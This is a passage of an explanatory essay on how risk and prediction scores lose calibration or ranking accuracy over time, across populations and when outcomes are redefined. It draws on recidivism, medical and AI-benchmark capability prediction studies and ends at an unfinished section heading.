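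That looks like a clear case of a stable ranking with a lower base rate, but differences in records could account for part of the gap. The Norwegian register covers only offences that led to a sentence, while many of the samples behind the norms also counted charges. This lowers the observed number of reoffenders, but it also lowers the expected number, because the researchers could not give men points for earlier charges that didn't lead to a sentence. The published data don't show which effect is larger.

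*A Static-99R Validation Study on Individuals With Mental Disorders* (Baudin, Nilsson and colleagues, 2021) followed a very different group, Swedish men convicted in the mid-1990s whom a court had sent for psychiatric investigation. For the 100 men with a full five years of follow-up, the AUC was 0.79 (0.70 to 0.87). The routine norms predicted 1.43 times as many reoffenders as there were, an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.70. The reported accuracy figures imply that only 11 men reoffended, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.3.

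The developers built the high-risk norms partly for mentally disordered men, but the routine norms fitted the Swedish group decisively better. An evaluator who chose the high-risk norms because of their description would have overstated these men's risk even more than one who used the routine norms.

### Two generations in Chicago

The Static-99R studies compare samples that differ in country, selection and record-keeping as well as in date. *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) compares people from Chicago born in different years, using data on 1,057 participants in a study of children that began in the mid-1990s. The researchers fitted models on people born between 1979 and 1988 and applied them to people born in the mid-1990s. The models predicted whether a person would be arrested between the ages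 of 17 and 24. One used six classic risk factors, including sex, self-control and family poverty, and another used 35 features of the child, family and neighbourhood.

To measure overprediction, the researchers fitted a straight line through zero to the predicted probabilities and the outcomes. The slope of that line is roughly an observed-to-expected ratio, not the calibration slope *b*. For the six-factor model, it was 0.97 in the older cohort and 0.53 in the younger one, so the model overpredicted arrest in the younger cohort by about 89%. The fuller model overpredicted by 56%. Overprediction appeared in every racial group the researchers examined, with slopes between 0.45 and 0.60 for the six-factor model.

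Many real risk scores rely heavily on criminal history, so the team added a record of any arrest at 17 or 18 and predicted arrests from 19 to 24. The slopes improved to 0.60 and 0.74, but substantial overprediction remained. Restricting the analysis to people with very low self-control did not remove it either.

A fall in the base rate would explain much of this. When the researchers fitted the six-factor model separately to each cohort, the intercept fell sharply, but some of the other coefficients changed too.

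| Predictor of arrest | Older cohort | Younger cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.651 | 0.615 |
| Low self-control | 0.300 | 0.325 |
| Single caregiver | 0.162 | 0.675 |
| First-generation immigrant caregiver | −0.498 | 0.453 |
| Family poverty | 0.209 | −0.112 |

Sex and self-control predicted arrest about equally well in both cohorts. Having an immigrant caregiver was associated with fewer arrests in the older cohort and more in the younger one. The change for family poverty is less certain (p = 0.07), and which coefficients differ between cohorts depends on which other variables the model includes. Still, if the coefficients are out of date, adjusting everyone's probability by the same factor can't fully correct the score.

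The ranking also got worse, though it is harder to say by how much. The AUC of the six-factor model fell from 0.726 to 0.669, and that of the fuller model from 0.730 to 0.712. Montana and colleagues also ranked the younger cohort twice, once with a model fitted on the older cohort and once with a model fitted on the younger one. On average, the two rankings agreed on only 53% of the people in the top quarter. The researchers attribute this to the change of cohort, because different methods fitted on the older cohort agreed on 65% to 98% of its top quarter. But those methods were all fitted to the same people, so they shared the same sampling error. Models fitted to two random halves of a single cohort would also disagree somewhat, so the 53% figure probably makes the effect of time look larger than it was. The modest fall in the fuller model's AUC also suggests a smaller effect.

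These people were also ordinary Chicago residents, most of whom had never been in prison. Montana and colleagues call for the same test on people who already have arrests or convictions. Until someone runs that test, we shouldn't treat the 89% as the likely error of PATTERN or Static-99R after ten years.

### Less crime or fewer arrests?

Major types of arrest in Chicago fell by at least two-thirds from the 1990s until recently. An earlier analysis of the same data by Neil and Sampson, which Montana and colleagues cite, found that changes in behaviour and policing contributed about equally to the differences between cohorts. Drug arrests depend heavily on police discretion, but leaving them out made almost no difference to the overprediction. Adding more census data on the neighbourhoods where people grew up didn't reduce it either. In *Marked by Time*, Sampson (2026) lists lead exposure,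 levels of violence and the growth of community organisations among the other conditions that changed between generations.

The same fall in arrests can call for different responses depending on its cause. Suppose 40 of 100 people in a high-risk band commit a crime, and police arrest 20 of them. Ten years later, police arrest only 10 of 100 people in the same band. If the number committing crimes has halved, the band is less dangerous, and the score should carry a lower probability. If 40 people still commit crimes and police now arrest a quarter of them, the probability of arrest has halved but the probability of crime has not changed. A court that lowered its estimate of danger in this second case would be wrong, even though the new figure would be calibrated to arrests.

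Policing can also change the ranking. If police cut back on arrests in some neighbourhoods more than in others, a person's neighbourhood will predict arrest differently even if everyone's behaviour stays the same. Deportation has a similar effect, since a man who has left the country can't appear in its later crime records. Lee and Hanson note that Static-99R seemed to overpredict reoffending among Latino men in the United States until researchers removed deported men from the analysis. The remaining men's reoffending rates looked much like the norms.

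EuroSCORE, which estimates a patient's chance of dying after heart surgery, drifted in the same direction. Its developers fitted it around 1999, and it overpredicted deaths in data from 2001 to 2011. Police priorities can't explain this drift, and whether a patient died is far less open to discretion. Either patients with a given score became more likely to survive, or hospitals began to record more risk factors and so gave similar patients higher scores. The second mechanism is the same as in Case C of the invented prison example.

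So a score can start to overestimate risk within a few years, even when the outcome it predicts is easy to count. But the EuroSCORE example doesn't establish how much of the change in Chicago came from behaviour.

### When the ranking fails

Researchers often summarize such evidence by saying that risk scores keep ranking people by risk, but the probabilities attached to the scores don't stay accurate. The routine Static-99R samples fit that summary well, and so do the Norwegian results, with the reservation about Norway's records. Sandbukt and colleagues also cite a review of 63 studies in which the original Static-99 predicted reoffending in 13 countries, including Canada and Japan.

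But the same literature has exceptions. A German study found that Static-99R could not predict new sexual offences among men who had immigrated from the Near East and North Africa. In Denmark, Static-99 predicted moderately well for men convicted of sexually abusing children and poorly for men convicted of rape, although that sample was small and highly selected. Chicago's six-factor model lost about a quarter of its advantage over chance.

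Probabilities don't always change much either. The Static-99R norms changed by at most about three percentage points between 2016 and 2021 at the scores quoted above. It is therefore reasonable to start by assuming that ranking will last when a score with varied indicators is applied across broadly similar populations of convicted people. That assumption is poor for a preselected group, for recent immigrants, or for a score built on family circumstances, whose link to arrest can change within a generation.

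It is still unclear how often to update scores. New York City used one pretrial score, which predicted whether defendants would fail to appear in court, from 2003 to 2020 without updating it. Montana and colleagues recommend frequent updates but don't claim to know the right interval. Many of the declines in arrests have also since stopped or reversed, so a score refitted at the low point could later underpredict.

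### Scores that go out of date for one person

A score can also become outdated as time passes for the individual. Most Static-99R items record a man's history and can't improve, so his total stays the same after release while his risk declines. In the routine norms, a man with a score of 5 has an 18.8% chance of reoffending within ten years and a projected 23.4% chance within twenty. If he gets through the first ten years without a new sexual offence, those figures imply a risk of about 6% over the next ten. That is close to the ten-year risk at release for a man with a score of 1.

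In their workbook, Helmus and colleagues therefore tell evaluators to keep the score but change its interpretation as offence-free years accumulate. In the workbook's chart, a new conviction for a non-sexual offence takes away 3.3 years of a man's credit for staying offence-free.

Scores built on changeable factors have the opposite weakness. The STABLE-2007 and a companion tool, the ACUTE-2007, rate things that can improve or worsen during supervision, so an old rating may describe circumstances that no longer exist. In *Dynamic Risk Scales Decay Over Time*, Lee, Babchishin and colleagues tracked both tools in two independent samples and found that their predictive accuracy declined as time passed since the assessment. New norms can't correct this because the rating itself is out of date, so a supervising officer has to assess the man again.

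## What happens when the predicted outcome is redefined?

Medical committees redefine diseases while doctors keep using scores fitted under the old definitions. Researchers also sometimes change the outcome when they test a score. In *External validation of multivariable prediction models*, Collins, de Groot and colleagues (2014) reviewed studies from 2010 that tested medical prediction models on new patients. Of the 45 studies that only tested an existing model, 17 (38%, 95% confidence interval 24% to 53%) deliberately used a different outcome from the original. In another six, the reviewers couldn't tell whether the definition was the same.

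There can be good reasons to redefine the outcome. A hospital may want to know whether a model that predicts diabetes found by a glucose test also works for diabetes that patients report themselves. A wider outcome always produces more events, so the change is most likely to show in calibration, but two-thirds of all 78 studies in the review did not report it. Often nobody could have checked it, because only nine of the 62 models that came as simple points scores included a way to turn the points into a probability.

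Differences in definition also make it hard to compare studies. *Prognostic Models for Predicting Coronary Heart Disease Risk* (Cortez-Sandoval, Eras Lévano and colleagues, 2026) pooled 13 studies of people with type 2 diabetes. Some studies counted heart attacks and coronary deaths, some counted procedures to reopen arteries, and some used findings on scans. The average AUC was 0.69, but the expected range in a new setting was 0.54 to 0.81. The patients and predictors differed too, so it is unclear how much of that spread comes from the definitions. Researchers have to apply two definitions to the same people to find out.

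### How added cases affect the ranking

Suppose a new definition keeps all the old cases and adds some more. Let w be the share of the new total that the old definition would have left out. Then

new AUC = (1 − w) × AUC for old cases + w × AUC for added cases

Both AUCs on the right side of the formula compare cases with the people who still don't have the outcome under the new definition. In the invented prison example where missed appointments were counted as reoffending, w was 0.43 and the score ranked the added cases no better than chance, an AUC of 0.5. The formula gives 0.57 × 0.73 + 0.43 × 0.5, or 0.63, as before.

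The damage therefore depends on how many cases are new and on how well the old score happens to pick them out.

### Fatty liver disease: almost the same patients

In 2023, liver specialists renamed non-alcoholic fatty liver disease (NAFLD) as metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease (MASLD). The new definition requires at least one cardiometabolic risk factor, such as excess weight, type 2 diabetes or high blood pressure. Doctors had spent years using a blood-test score called FIB-4 to look for fibrosis, or scarring, in NAFLD patients:

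FIB-4 = (age × AST) / (platelet count × √ALT)

AST and ALT are enzymes that leak into the blood from damaged liver cells. Doctors wanted to know whether the evidence for FIB-4 still applied to patients with the new diagnosis.

Younossi, Paik and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical profiles and mortality rates are similar for metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease*, found that 99% of 6,429 NAFLD patients in their own database met the MASLD criteria, and that FIB-4 was equally accurate under both definitions. The equal accuracy was almost inevitable, because only about 64 patients failed to meet the new criteria, so the two accuracy figures describe nearly the same people. In a US population survey, 5.29% of NAFLD cases fell outside the new definition.

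The share of patients who lose the diagnosis varies by region. The clinic patients had an average body mass index of 35.4, and 95% qualified on body mass index alone. *Metabolic Dysfunction-Associated Steatotic Liver Disease (MASLD) and Nonalcoholic Fatty Liver Disease (NAFLD)* (2024), a larger analysis of 11,552 patients in several regions, found 97.4% agreement overall but 90.0% in Southeast Asia. That region supplied 15% of the patients and, going by the published percentages, more than half of those who lost the diagnosis. Among the 4,675 patients with biopsies, FIB-4's accuracy for fibrosis was again identical under both names. But its accuracy across the whole group is weak evidence of its accuracy in the leaner patients who lost the diagnosis, who are the ones the redefinition affects.

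The liver case is also a weaker test than it appears, because the specialists changed who counts as a patient but not the outcome that FIB-4 predicts. That outcome is fibrosis, which pathologists stage from a biopsy in the same way whatever the disease is called. The redefinition is therefore closer to a small change in the mix of cases. It would have changed the predicted outcome for a score that predicts who will develop fatty liver disease.

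FIB-4 also seems to work in MetALD, a new, separate diagnosis for patients with cardiometabolic risk factors who drink moderately. *Blood-based non-invasive tests show comparable accuracy in MetALD and MASLD* reports similar accuracy for advanced fibrosis in both groups. That makes sense if the link between the blood tests and scarring doesn't depend much on which label the patient has.

### Sepsis: one patient in ten changes status

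Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and no single test can confirm it. Earlier definitions relied on SIRS, a short list of signs of inflammation such as fever and a fast pulse. *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score* found that, among patients with suspected infection, 92% of those who died within 28 days met the SIRS criteria, as did about 59% of survivors. The 2016 definition, Sepsis-3, instead requires suspected infection and a rise of at least two points on SOFA, a score for failure in six organ systems. An alarm fitted to an earlier definition would have learned to flag feverish patients with no failing organs, whom the 2016 definition excludes.

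Specialists revised SOFA in October 2025 to match modern intensive care. Because SOFA is part of the definition of sepsis, revising it also changes who counts as having sepsis. In *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied both versions to the records of 74,615 adults with suspected infection in American and Dutch intensive care units. The records end in 2022, so doctors had not used the new score to treat these patients.

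| Sepsis according to | Patients | Share | Died in intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 33,701 | 45.2% | 15.6% |
| New SOFA only | 5,103 | 6.8% | 9.2% |
| Old SOFA only | 2,646 | 3.5% | 8.3% |
| Neither | 33,165 | 44.5% | 6.7% |

Most of the disagreement came from the lung and kidney scores. The new version measures urine output relative to body weight, so heavier patients reach the threshold sooner. It also accepts oxygen readings from a skin sensor when blood-gas results are missing. Other changes lower scores instead of raising them. For example, a patient on a low dose of norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, used to get three points and now gets two.

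These changes partly cancel out in the totals. The number of sepsis cases rises from 36,347 to 38,804, or about 7%, and the share of sepsis patients who die in intensive care falls from 15.1% to 14.8%. A hospital that tracked only those two numbers could easily miss that 7,749 patients had changed status.

Zhu and colleagues did not test an existing sepsis alarm on the new labels, but their counts allow a rough estimate of the effect. An alarm that was right on average under the old definition would now predict about 6% too few cases. Patients who have sepsis only under the new definition make up 13% of the new cases. If the alarm had an AUC of 0.80 and ranked these added patients no better than chance, its AUC would fall to about 0.76, leaving aside the smaller group who lose the diagnosis. The true loss is probably smaller, since the added patients died more often than patients without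 sepsis and so presumably looked somewhat sicker. Their death rate was still much closer to that of patients without sepsis than to the core group's.

Zhu and colleagues tested how well each version predicts death, an outcome that nobody had redefined. In hospitals not used for model fitting, the AUC was 0.720 with the old SOFA and 0.743 with the new one, a difference that could be chance. The original report on the revision found a similarly small gain, from 0.77 to 0.79, according to *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2*. So a revision can change the diagnosis of one patient in ten while barely affecting how well the score ranks patients by their risk of dying, and comparing only the mortality figures would miss that change.

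Zhu and colleagues advise hospitals to use both versions until experts agree on updated criteria. The Amsterdam data give weaker support for treating the newly labelled patients as seriously ill, because neither group with conflicting labels died in intensive care significantly more often than patients without sepsis. The Amsterdam database was the smallest of the three and included many patients recovering from planned surgery.

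### Heart failure joins the outcome

For years, American doctors estimated heart risk with the Pooled Cohort Equations, which predict atherosclerotic disease, mainly heart attacks and strokes. In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced the PREVENT equations. Their main outcome is total cardiovascular disease, which combines atherosclerotic disease and heart failure, but they also give a separate risk for each.

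Heart failure and atherosclerotic disease share many risk factors, but not all. PREVENT's atherosclerotic equation uses age, cholesterol, blood pressure, kidney function, diabetes, smoking and current treatment. *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* explains that the heart-failure equation leaves out cholesterol and adds body mass index. The Pooled Cohort Equations rely partly on cholesterol and ignore weight, so they would probably rank the added heart-failure cases less well than heart attacks. They would probably still do better than chance, because age, blood pressure, diabetes and smoking matter for both.

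The old equations' probabilities could also be wrong in a way that is harder to spot. Suppose the equations expect 90 atherosclerotic events among 1,000 people, but only 60 occur. The observed-to-expected ratio is 0.67. If 30 other people develop heart failure, an outcome that includes both diseases has 90 events, and the ratio is 1. The equations look accurate only because their overestimate of atherosclerotic events equals the number of heart failure cases they omit. A doctor who used them to choose treatment for atherosclerotic disease would still overtreat.

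These numbers are invented, but overestimation was a real concern. *Combination of Cardiovascular, Kidney, and Metabolic Diseases in a Syndrome Named Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic* lists overestimation among the association's reasons for new equations, along with less smoking, lower cholesterol and wider use of blood-pressure drugs. The developers fitted PREVENT on about 3.3 million people and tested it on another 3.3 million. PREVENT estimates lower atherosclerotic risk than the old equations, and *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment and Lipid-Lowering Therapy Recommendations in Primary Prevention* notes that the gap grows with age and is larger for Black patients.

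PREVENT usually does better than the older equations in direct comparisons. Among 1,998 Black and White adults in *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health*, its AUC for cardiovascular death within ten years was 0.77, versus 0.71 for the older equations. About 55 people died of cardiovascular disease, so both figures are imprecise. *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations* (Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues, 2024) found that PREVENT had better ranking and calibration for fatal events in nationally representative US data.

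At least part of this improvement must come from newer data and extra predictors such as kidney function, rather than from the redefinition. In *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025) studied 361,778 primary care patients and found that PREVENT's atherosclerotic equation, which leaves out heart failure, also outperformed the Pooled Cohort Equations.

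Even when a score is fitted to the new outcome, its probabilities can still be wrong for some groups. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* reports that PREVENT ranked patients by total cardiovascular risk about equally well in two groups, with a C index (a version of the AUC for events that unfold over time) of 0.764 for White patients and 0.773 for Asian patients. On a calibration measure where 1 means the predictions are right on average, PREVENT scored 0.84 for White patients and 1.18 for Asian patients, so the errors went in opposite directions.

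### Arrest, charge or conviction

Criminal justice agencies can record reoffending at arrest, charge or conviction. Prosecutors and courts drop some cases along the way, so switching from arrest to conviction narrows what counts as reoffending. This can make the scores better or worse at ranking people by risk, depending on which cases are dropped.

The invented prison score can show both possibilities. Suppose its 115 events are arrests. In one version, half of the arrests in every risk band end in conviction. In the other, the share is 30% in the low band, 50% in the medium band and 70% in the high band, perhaps because prosecutors more often pursue people with long records.

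| Outcome | Events (low / medium / high) | Total | Observed-to-expected | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 30 / 45 / 40 | 115 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Conviction, same rate in each band | 15 / 22.5 / 20 | 57.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Conviction, higher rate in higher bands | 9 / 22.5 / 28 | 59.5 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Both versions halve the number of events without changing anyone's behavior, but the AUC falls slightly in the first and rises in the second. The score looks more accurate in the second because the score and prosecutors' decisions both depend on criminal history, so a developer who reported only the 0.79 would be taking credit for predicting those decisions.

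The Static-99R results from Norway, where only sentences counted as reoffending, suggest that redefining the outcome could greatly change the number of events counted. If the norms had counted only charges, and 56% of charged men in Norway were later sentenced, that alone would explain the observed-to-expected ratio of about 0.56 (ignoring the points that men lose when earlier charges don't count). The Canadian samples suggest the same, but they also came from different decades. These comparisons can't show whether the ranking changes too. To find out, researchers would need to score one group once and then count their arrests, charges and convictions separately.

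### When an old score is likely to survive

The cases suggest some conditions under which a score keeps working after the predicted outcome is redefined, but none of the studies was designed to test them.

Overlap between old and new cases seems to matter most, and when it is very high the other conditions hardly matter. For example, if a score has an AUC of 0.75 for the old cases, and 5% of the cases under the new definition are additions that it ranks no better than chance, the AUC falls only to about 0.74. But the overlap has to be high among the people the score will be used on. The liver definitions agree for 99% of patients in one database and 90% in Southeast Asia. The measure of overlap also has to count both added and removed cases, because most of the reclassification did not show in the sepsis totals.

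With less overlap, more depends on whether the added cases share the old risk factors. If additions make up 30% of the new cases, the same score's AUC falls to 0.68 when it ranks them at chance, but only to 0.74 when it ranks them with an AUC of 0.70. Missed appointments are in the first situation, and heart failure is probably nearer the second. The AUC could fall further than these figures suggest if the score ranks the added cases worse than chance, which could happen when they are mostly people with low scores, such as young patients on a score dominated by age.

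Shared risk factors help preserve the ranking of people by risk, but they do much less to keep the predicted probabilities accurate. Even if heart failure had exactly the same causes as heart attacks, adding it to the predicted outcome would raise the number of events at every score, so the old percentages would be too low unless they had been too high before.

Sepsis adds a further complication because the SOFA score helps define it. If a hospital uses SOFA measurements to predict sepsis, the predictions will partly match the diagnosis simply because both use SOFA. Revising the definition could then make the predictions look more accurate without helping anyone find sick patients sooner.

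### Targets that were wrong from the start

Some tools fail even when the predicted outcome is not redefined, because their developers trained them on a recorded outcome that never matched the tool's purpose. In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues examined ten papers from 2023 and 2024, each presenting a machine-learning tool that used the free text in patients' records to inform clinical decisions. For each paper, they compared what the tool predicted with what it would have to predict to meet its stated clinical goal. The two didn't match in three of the ten papers.

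One team wanted a tool to match patients with back pain to the best treatment. Their data showed which treatment each patient was referred to but not whether it worked, so the tool learned to predict referrals. Another team wanted to detect depression that cancer doctors missed. In the records they used, patients whose depression nobody had noticed counted as not depressed.

The third team wanted to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists according to a hospital's priority guidelines. It trained its tool on past decisions, which didn't always follow the guidelines and sometimes predated them. The hospital had in effect redefined urgency, and the tool learned the older meaning. The developers knew this, but too few records followed the guidelines, and relabelling the rest would have taken too long.

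Kernahan and colleagues found that all three teams discussed these problems openly in their papers and carried on because the data could still serve other goals, such as automating a slow process or testing whether an extra source of data improved predictions. The teams were less open in their summaries. For example, the abstract of the back-pain paper refers to "suggesting optimal treatments", which the tool couldn't do.

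Three out of ten is a very rough estimate. With so few papers, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and the search covered only one type of tool. The researchers also lacked full access to the underlying data, so they may have missed mismatches that the papers didn't mention. Such tools may still be worth building, since copying past triage decisions quickly could save staff time. Kernahan and colleagues reply that the teams never asked whether faster decisions were worthwhile if they were no better, and warn that automation can entrench old standards.

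A mismatch between recorded diagnoses and actual illness can later look like drift. If a hospital began to screen every cancer patient for depression, recorded cases would rise and the depression tool would seem to have become less accurate, even though it had been missing those patients from the beginning. A test against the old records could not have revealed the problem, because those patients' depression had not been recorded.

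## Do scores fitted on past AI systems predict the abilities of new ones?

AI evaluators can check a prediction much faster than a prison service can. If they use a model's answers to 50 questions to predict its result on a whole benchmark, they only have to run the remaining questions to measure the error. The predicted outcome is ability on other tasks, which is still very different from harm. But the familiar transport problem remains, because evaluators fit the score on older and usually weaker models, then apply it to newer ones.

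### Fifty questions in place of a whole benchmark

Testing a model on full benchmarks is expensive. Running one large model on HELM, a collection of benchmarks, took 4,200 GPU hours. Researchers have therefore proposed many ways to ask a model a few questions and predict how it would do on the rest. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt compared 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025).

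For each benchmark, Zhang and colleagues had every answer from at least 84 models. They gave each method all the answers from the "source" models but no more than 50 from each "target" model, then used it to estimate what share of the full benchmark each target model got right. They scored each method on the average gap between its estimates and the true shares, in percentage points.

The simplest method is to ask 50 random questions and take the share answered correctly, without using the source models. Its average gap is 4.8 points, so a more complex method is worth using only if it has a smaller gap.

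Most of the methods did when the researchers picked source and target models at random from the same pool. This is interpolation, because a new model usually resembles some of the source models. One of the best methods was also very simple. The researchers asked the target model 50 random questions, then used a regression fitted on the source models to predict its full score from the answers.

To test extrapolation, the researchers used the weakest half of the models as sources and the strongest 30% as targets, which is closer to the situation someone faces when testing a new frontier model.

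| Method | Average gap, similar models | Average gap, stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct on 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Item response theory | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Item response theory plus a weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting | 3.3 | 4.0 |

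The regressions went from the most accurate methods to some of the least accurate. Asking more questions hardly helped. With 200 questions, the gap for the plain regression was still 11.1 points, while the simple share correct came within 2.0 points. The regression's error was therefore mostly bias, probably because this type of regression pulls its predictions towards the scores it was fitted on, and no source model had scored as high as the targets. The methods based on item response theory lost much less accuracy, but they no longer beat the random sample.

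The test was harsher than most real cases because it left out models of middling ability, whereas evaluators usually have at least a few recent models to calibrate on. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a target model and the source models got the same questions right and wrong, beyond what chance would produce given their overall accuracy. For almost every method except the plain random sample, the error was larger when this agreement was lower. The correlations were mostly modest, and stronger models may also be less similar to the sources, so this study can't separate the effect of ability from that of similarity.

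### A correction that needs less from the old models

Augmented inverse propensity weighting, or AIPW, was the only method that beat the random sample on average for stronger models. It did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. For each new model, it fits a regression that predicts which questions the model will get right from which older models got them right. It then uses those predictions only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample:

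estimate = share correct on the sample + (average prediction for all questions − average prediction for the sample)

Suppose a new model gets 35 of 50 questions right, or 70%. The regression predicts 69% on those 50 questions and 63% on the whole benchmark, which suggests that the sample is six points easier than the benchmark. Subtracting six points from the model's 70% gives an estimate of 64%. If the regression underrated the new model by ten points on every question, the two predictions would be 59% and 53%, but they would still differ by six points, so the estimate would still be 64%. The ordinary regression's estimate would fall by ten points, because it uses the prediction itself as the estimate.

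As the sample grows, AIPW's estimate approaches the right answer even if its predictions are poor. But with poor predictions, it improves little on a random sample. It reduced the random sample's error by 30% for similar models and 13% for stronger ones. With 200 questions, the reduction for stronger models fell to 2%.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a random sample of twice as many questions beats every other method. Their averages clearly support this for stronger models, where the gap was 3.1 points with 100 random questions and 4.0 with AIPW on 50. The averages don't support it for similar models, where the regression on 50 questions had a smaller gap (2.9) than 100 random questions (3.3). An evaluator who suspects that a new model is unlike the old ones should still pay for more questions.

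### Predicting the next half-year's models

More questions only help while the new model still gets some of them wrong. Once the leading models solve nearly everything, the benchmark is saturated and their scores no longer tell them apart. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether evaluators can then learn something from how a model solves easy tasks. The test replays history in four steps:

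1. Group models by the half-year of their release, usually eight to a group. Each group serves as the reference for the next one.
2. Call a task saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it.
3. Give the prediction method only transcripts of saturated tasks that a model solved correctly. A transcript includes the model's visible reasoning and its use of tools.
4. Predict θ, the model's ability on the remaining, harder tasks, and compare it with the θ that item response theory gives from the model's actual results on them.

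The main results cover 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, tested on science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The baseline, which assigns every new model the average ability of the reference group, had a mean squared error of 1.37, compared with 0.26 for pairwise judging, the best method. These correspond to typical errors of about 1.2 and 0.5 in units of θ.

In pairwise judging, a language model reads two correct solutions to the same task and picks the one that it thinks came from the more capable model. The researchers convert the share of comparisons that a new model wins into log odds, and then into ability:

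predicted θ = θ of the reference model + log odds of winning / k

The number k measures how strongly the judge's choices respond to real differences in ability. The researchers estimate it by having the judge compare the reference models, whose abilities are known, with each other. If the judge prefers the new model to a reference model in 150 of 200 comparisons, the log odds are about 1.1. Dividing by k gives the estimated difference in ability, which is 1.1 units if k = 1 but only about 0.5 if k = 2. The method averages such estimates over reference models and benchmarks, with some pull towards the reference average. Because k is estimated from the reference models, the method assumes that it is the same for new models.

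The other methods were less reliable. Asking the judge to rate one transcript at a time from 1 to 10 gave an error of 1.01, and a regression on simple text features, such as length and hedging words, gave 0.86. Neither was significantly better than the baseline once the researchers accounted for the predictions' uncertainty.

The baseline is easy to beat, though, because it assumes no progress. A less naive rule would assume that the average model improves by as much as it did in the previous half-year. The published ability estimates allow only a rough comparison with this rule because they include the easy tasks. In science, the rule would have cut the baseline's error by about 60% over the two periods, while pairwise judging cut it by 68%. In mathematics, the rule would have predicted too much progress in early 2026, when the average gain fell from about 1.1 units to about 0.4. Pairwise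 judging did best in coding and cybersecurity, where the data don't go back far enough to test the rule on both periods.

The definition of saturation is also loose, because weaker reference models could still fail "saturated" tasks. Their transcripts therefore came from a slightly different set of tasks. When the researchers required all eight reference models to solve a task, the error of pairwise judging rose from 19% to 65% of the baseline's, and in science pairwise judging was no better than the baseline. Its error was lowest in cybersecurity and coding, at 16% and 23% of the baseline's, perhaps because two agents can solve the same task in very different ways.

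Developers of closed models usually hide their models' reasoning. When the researchers tried pairwise judging on six closed models in coding, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, without showing the judge any reasoning, it beat the baseline for all six.

### When reasoning models arrived

The researchers also ran the science and mathematics tests on earlier periods, back to early 2024. Reasoning models, which developers had trained to write out their working at length before answering, first appeared in the data in early 2025. In mathematics, five of the eight new models were reasoning models, while none of the reference models were.

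Pairwise judging had a squared error of 0.24 for the three new models that weren't reasoning models and 6.20 for the five that were. The judge underestimated all five reasoning models, by between 2.1 and 3.0 units. If a model has an even chance of solving a task, an underestimate of 2.5 units would put that chance at about 8%. Over all eight models, pairwise judging did worse than assigning the old average, with a squared error of 3.97 against 3.41.

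The regression on text features failed far more badly, with an error of 578. Its features included the presence and length of visible reasoning, which had hardly varied among the older models. The regression probably fitted a weight to tiny differences in these features and then applied it to huge ones.

The judge's unfamiliarity with long reasoning may explain part of the error. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error to 3.37, but with only five models that could be chance, and the error was still much higher than for the other three. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, was also weaker than the models it assessed. Averaging the predictions of three judges lowered the error for the period from 3.97 to 2.75.

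A judge may favour answers that include a long derivation. In an example from the paper, two models gave the same correct answer to a physics question, one from memory and the other with a derivation. The judge preferred the derivation whichever answer came first and praised its rigour, but missed a mistake in it. Long derivations may well go with ability in one generation of models. If developers train the next generation to be brief, the same judge could underrate it.

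### A new kind of system or a higher level?

In the main test, pairwise judging's error didn't grow as new models moved further above the best reference model, but every other method's error grew. Together with the failure in early 2025, this suggests that a change in how models work can matter more than a rise in ability.

But the reasoning models were also much better at mathematics than any earlier model, so the comparison of 0.24 with 6.20 does not separate the effect of a model's type from the effect of its ability. The three ordinary models were all close to the range of the reference group.

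The published estimates help to separate the effect of greater ability from the effect of a new kind of model. Two early reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, were about 0.8 units above the best reference model in mathematics, and the judge underestimated both by more than 2 units. In late 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.7 were about 0.9 units above the best model in a reference group that by then included reasoning models. The average error for that period was 0.27 over eight models, which means neither prediction can have been off by more than 1.5 units. A similar lead over the reference models therefore led to smaller errors once the judge's calibration included models of the same kind.

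A separate test in science supports the same conclusion. The researchers made predictions for models one or two half-year periods before or after the reference group. The error averaged 0.14 at one period and 0.59 at two, with no clear difference between newer and older models. If higher ability were the whole problem, the error should have been smaller for the older, weaker models. The method broke down over longer gaps. For early-2026 models, the error was 0.25 with reference models from the previous half-year and 10.39 with reference models from 2023.

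Not all the results suggest that predictions fail because the type of model changes, rather than its level of ability. The same new reasoning models were in the science test in early 2025, but pairwise judging still beat the baseline there (0.65 against 1.16). In early 2026 it did worse than the baseline in mathematics (0.57 against 0.41), without any comparable change in the type of model. The evidence that type matters more than level therefore comes mainly from one transition, in one subject, with five models. It is still enough reason to doubt a calibration when a developer changes how its models work, even if their benchmark scores have barely moved.

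Something similar happened in Chicago, where having an immigrant caregiver went from predicting fewer arrests to predicting more. In both cases, an indicator's link to the outcome changed in a way no one could have predicted from the old group's data. The causes are unrelated, so the size of the error in one case can't be used to estimate the size of the error in the other.

### How many models does a reliable scale need?

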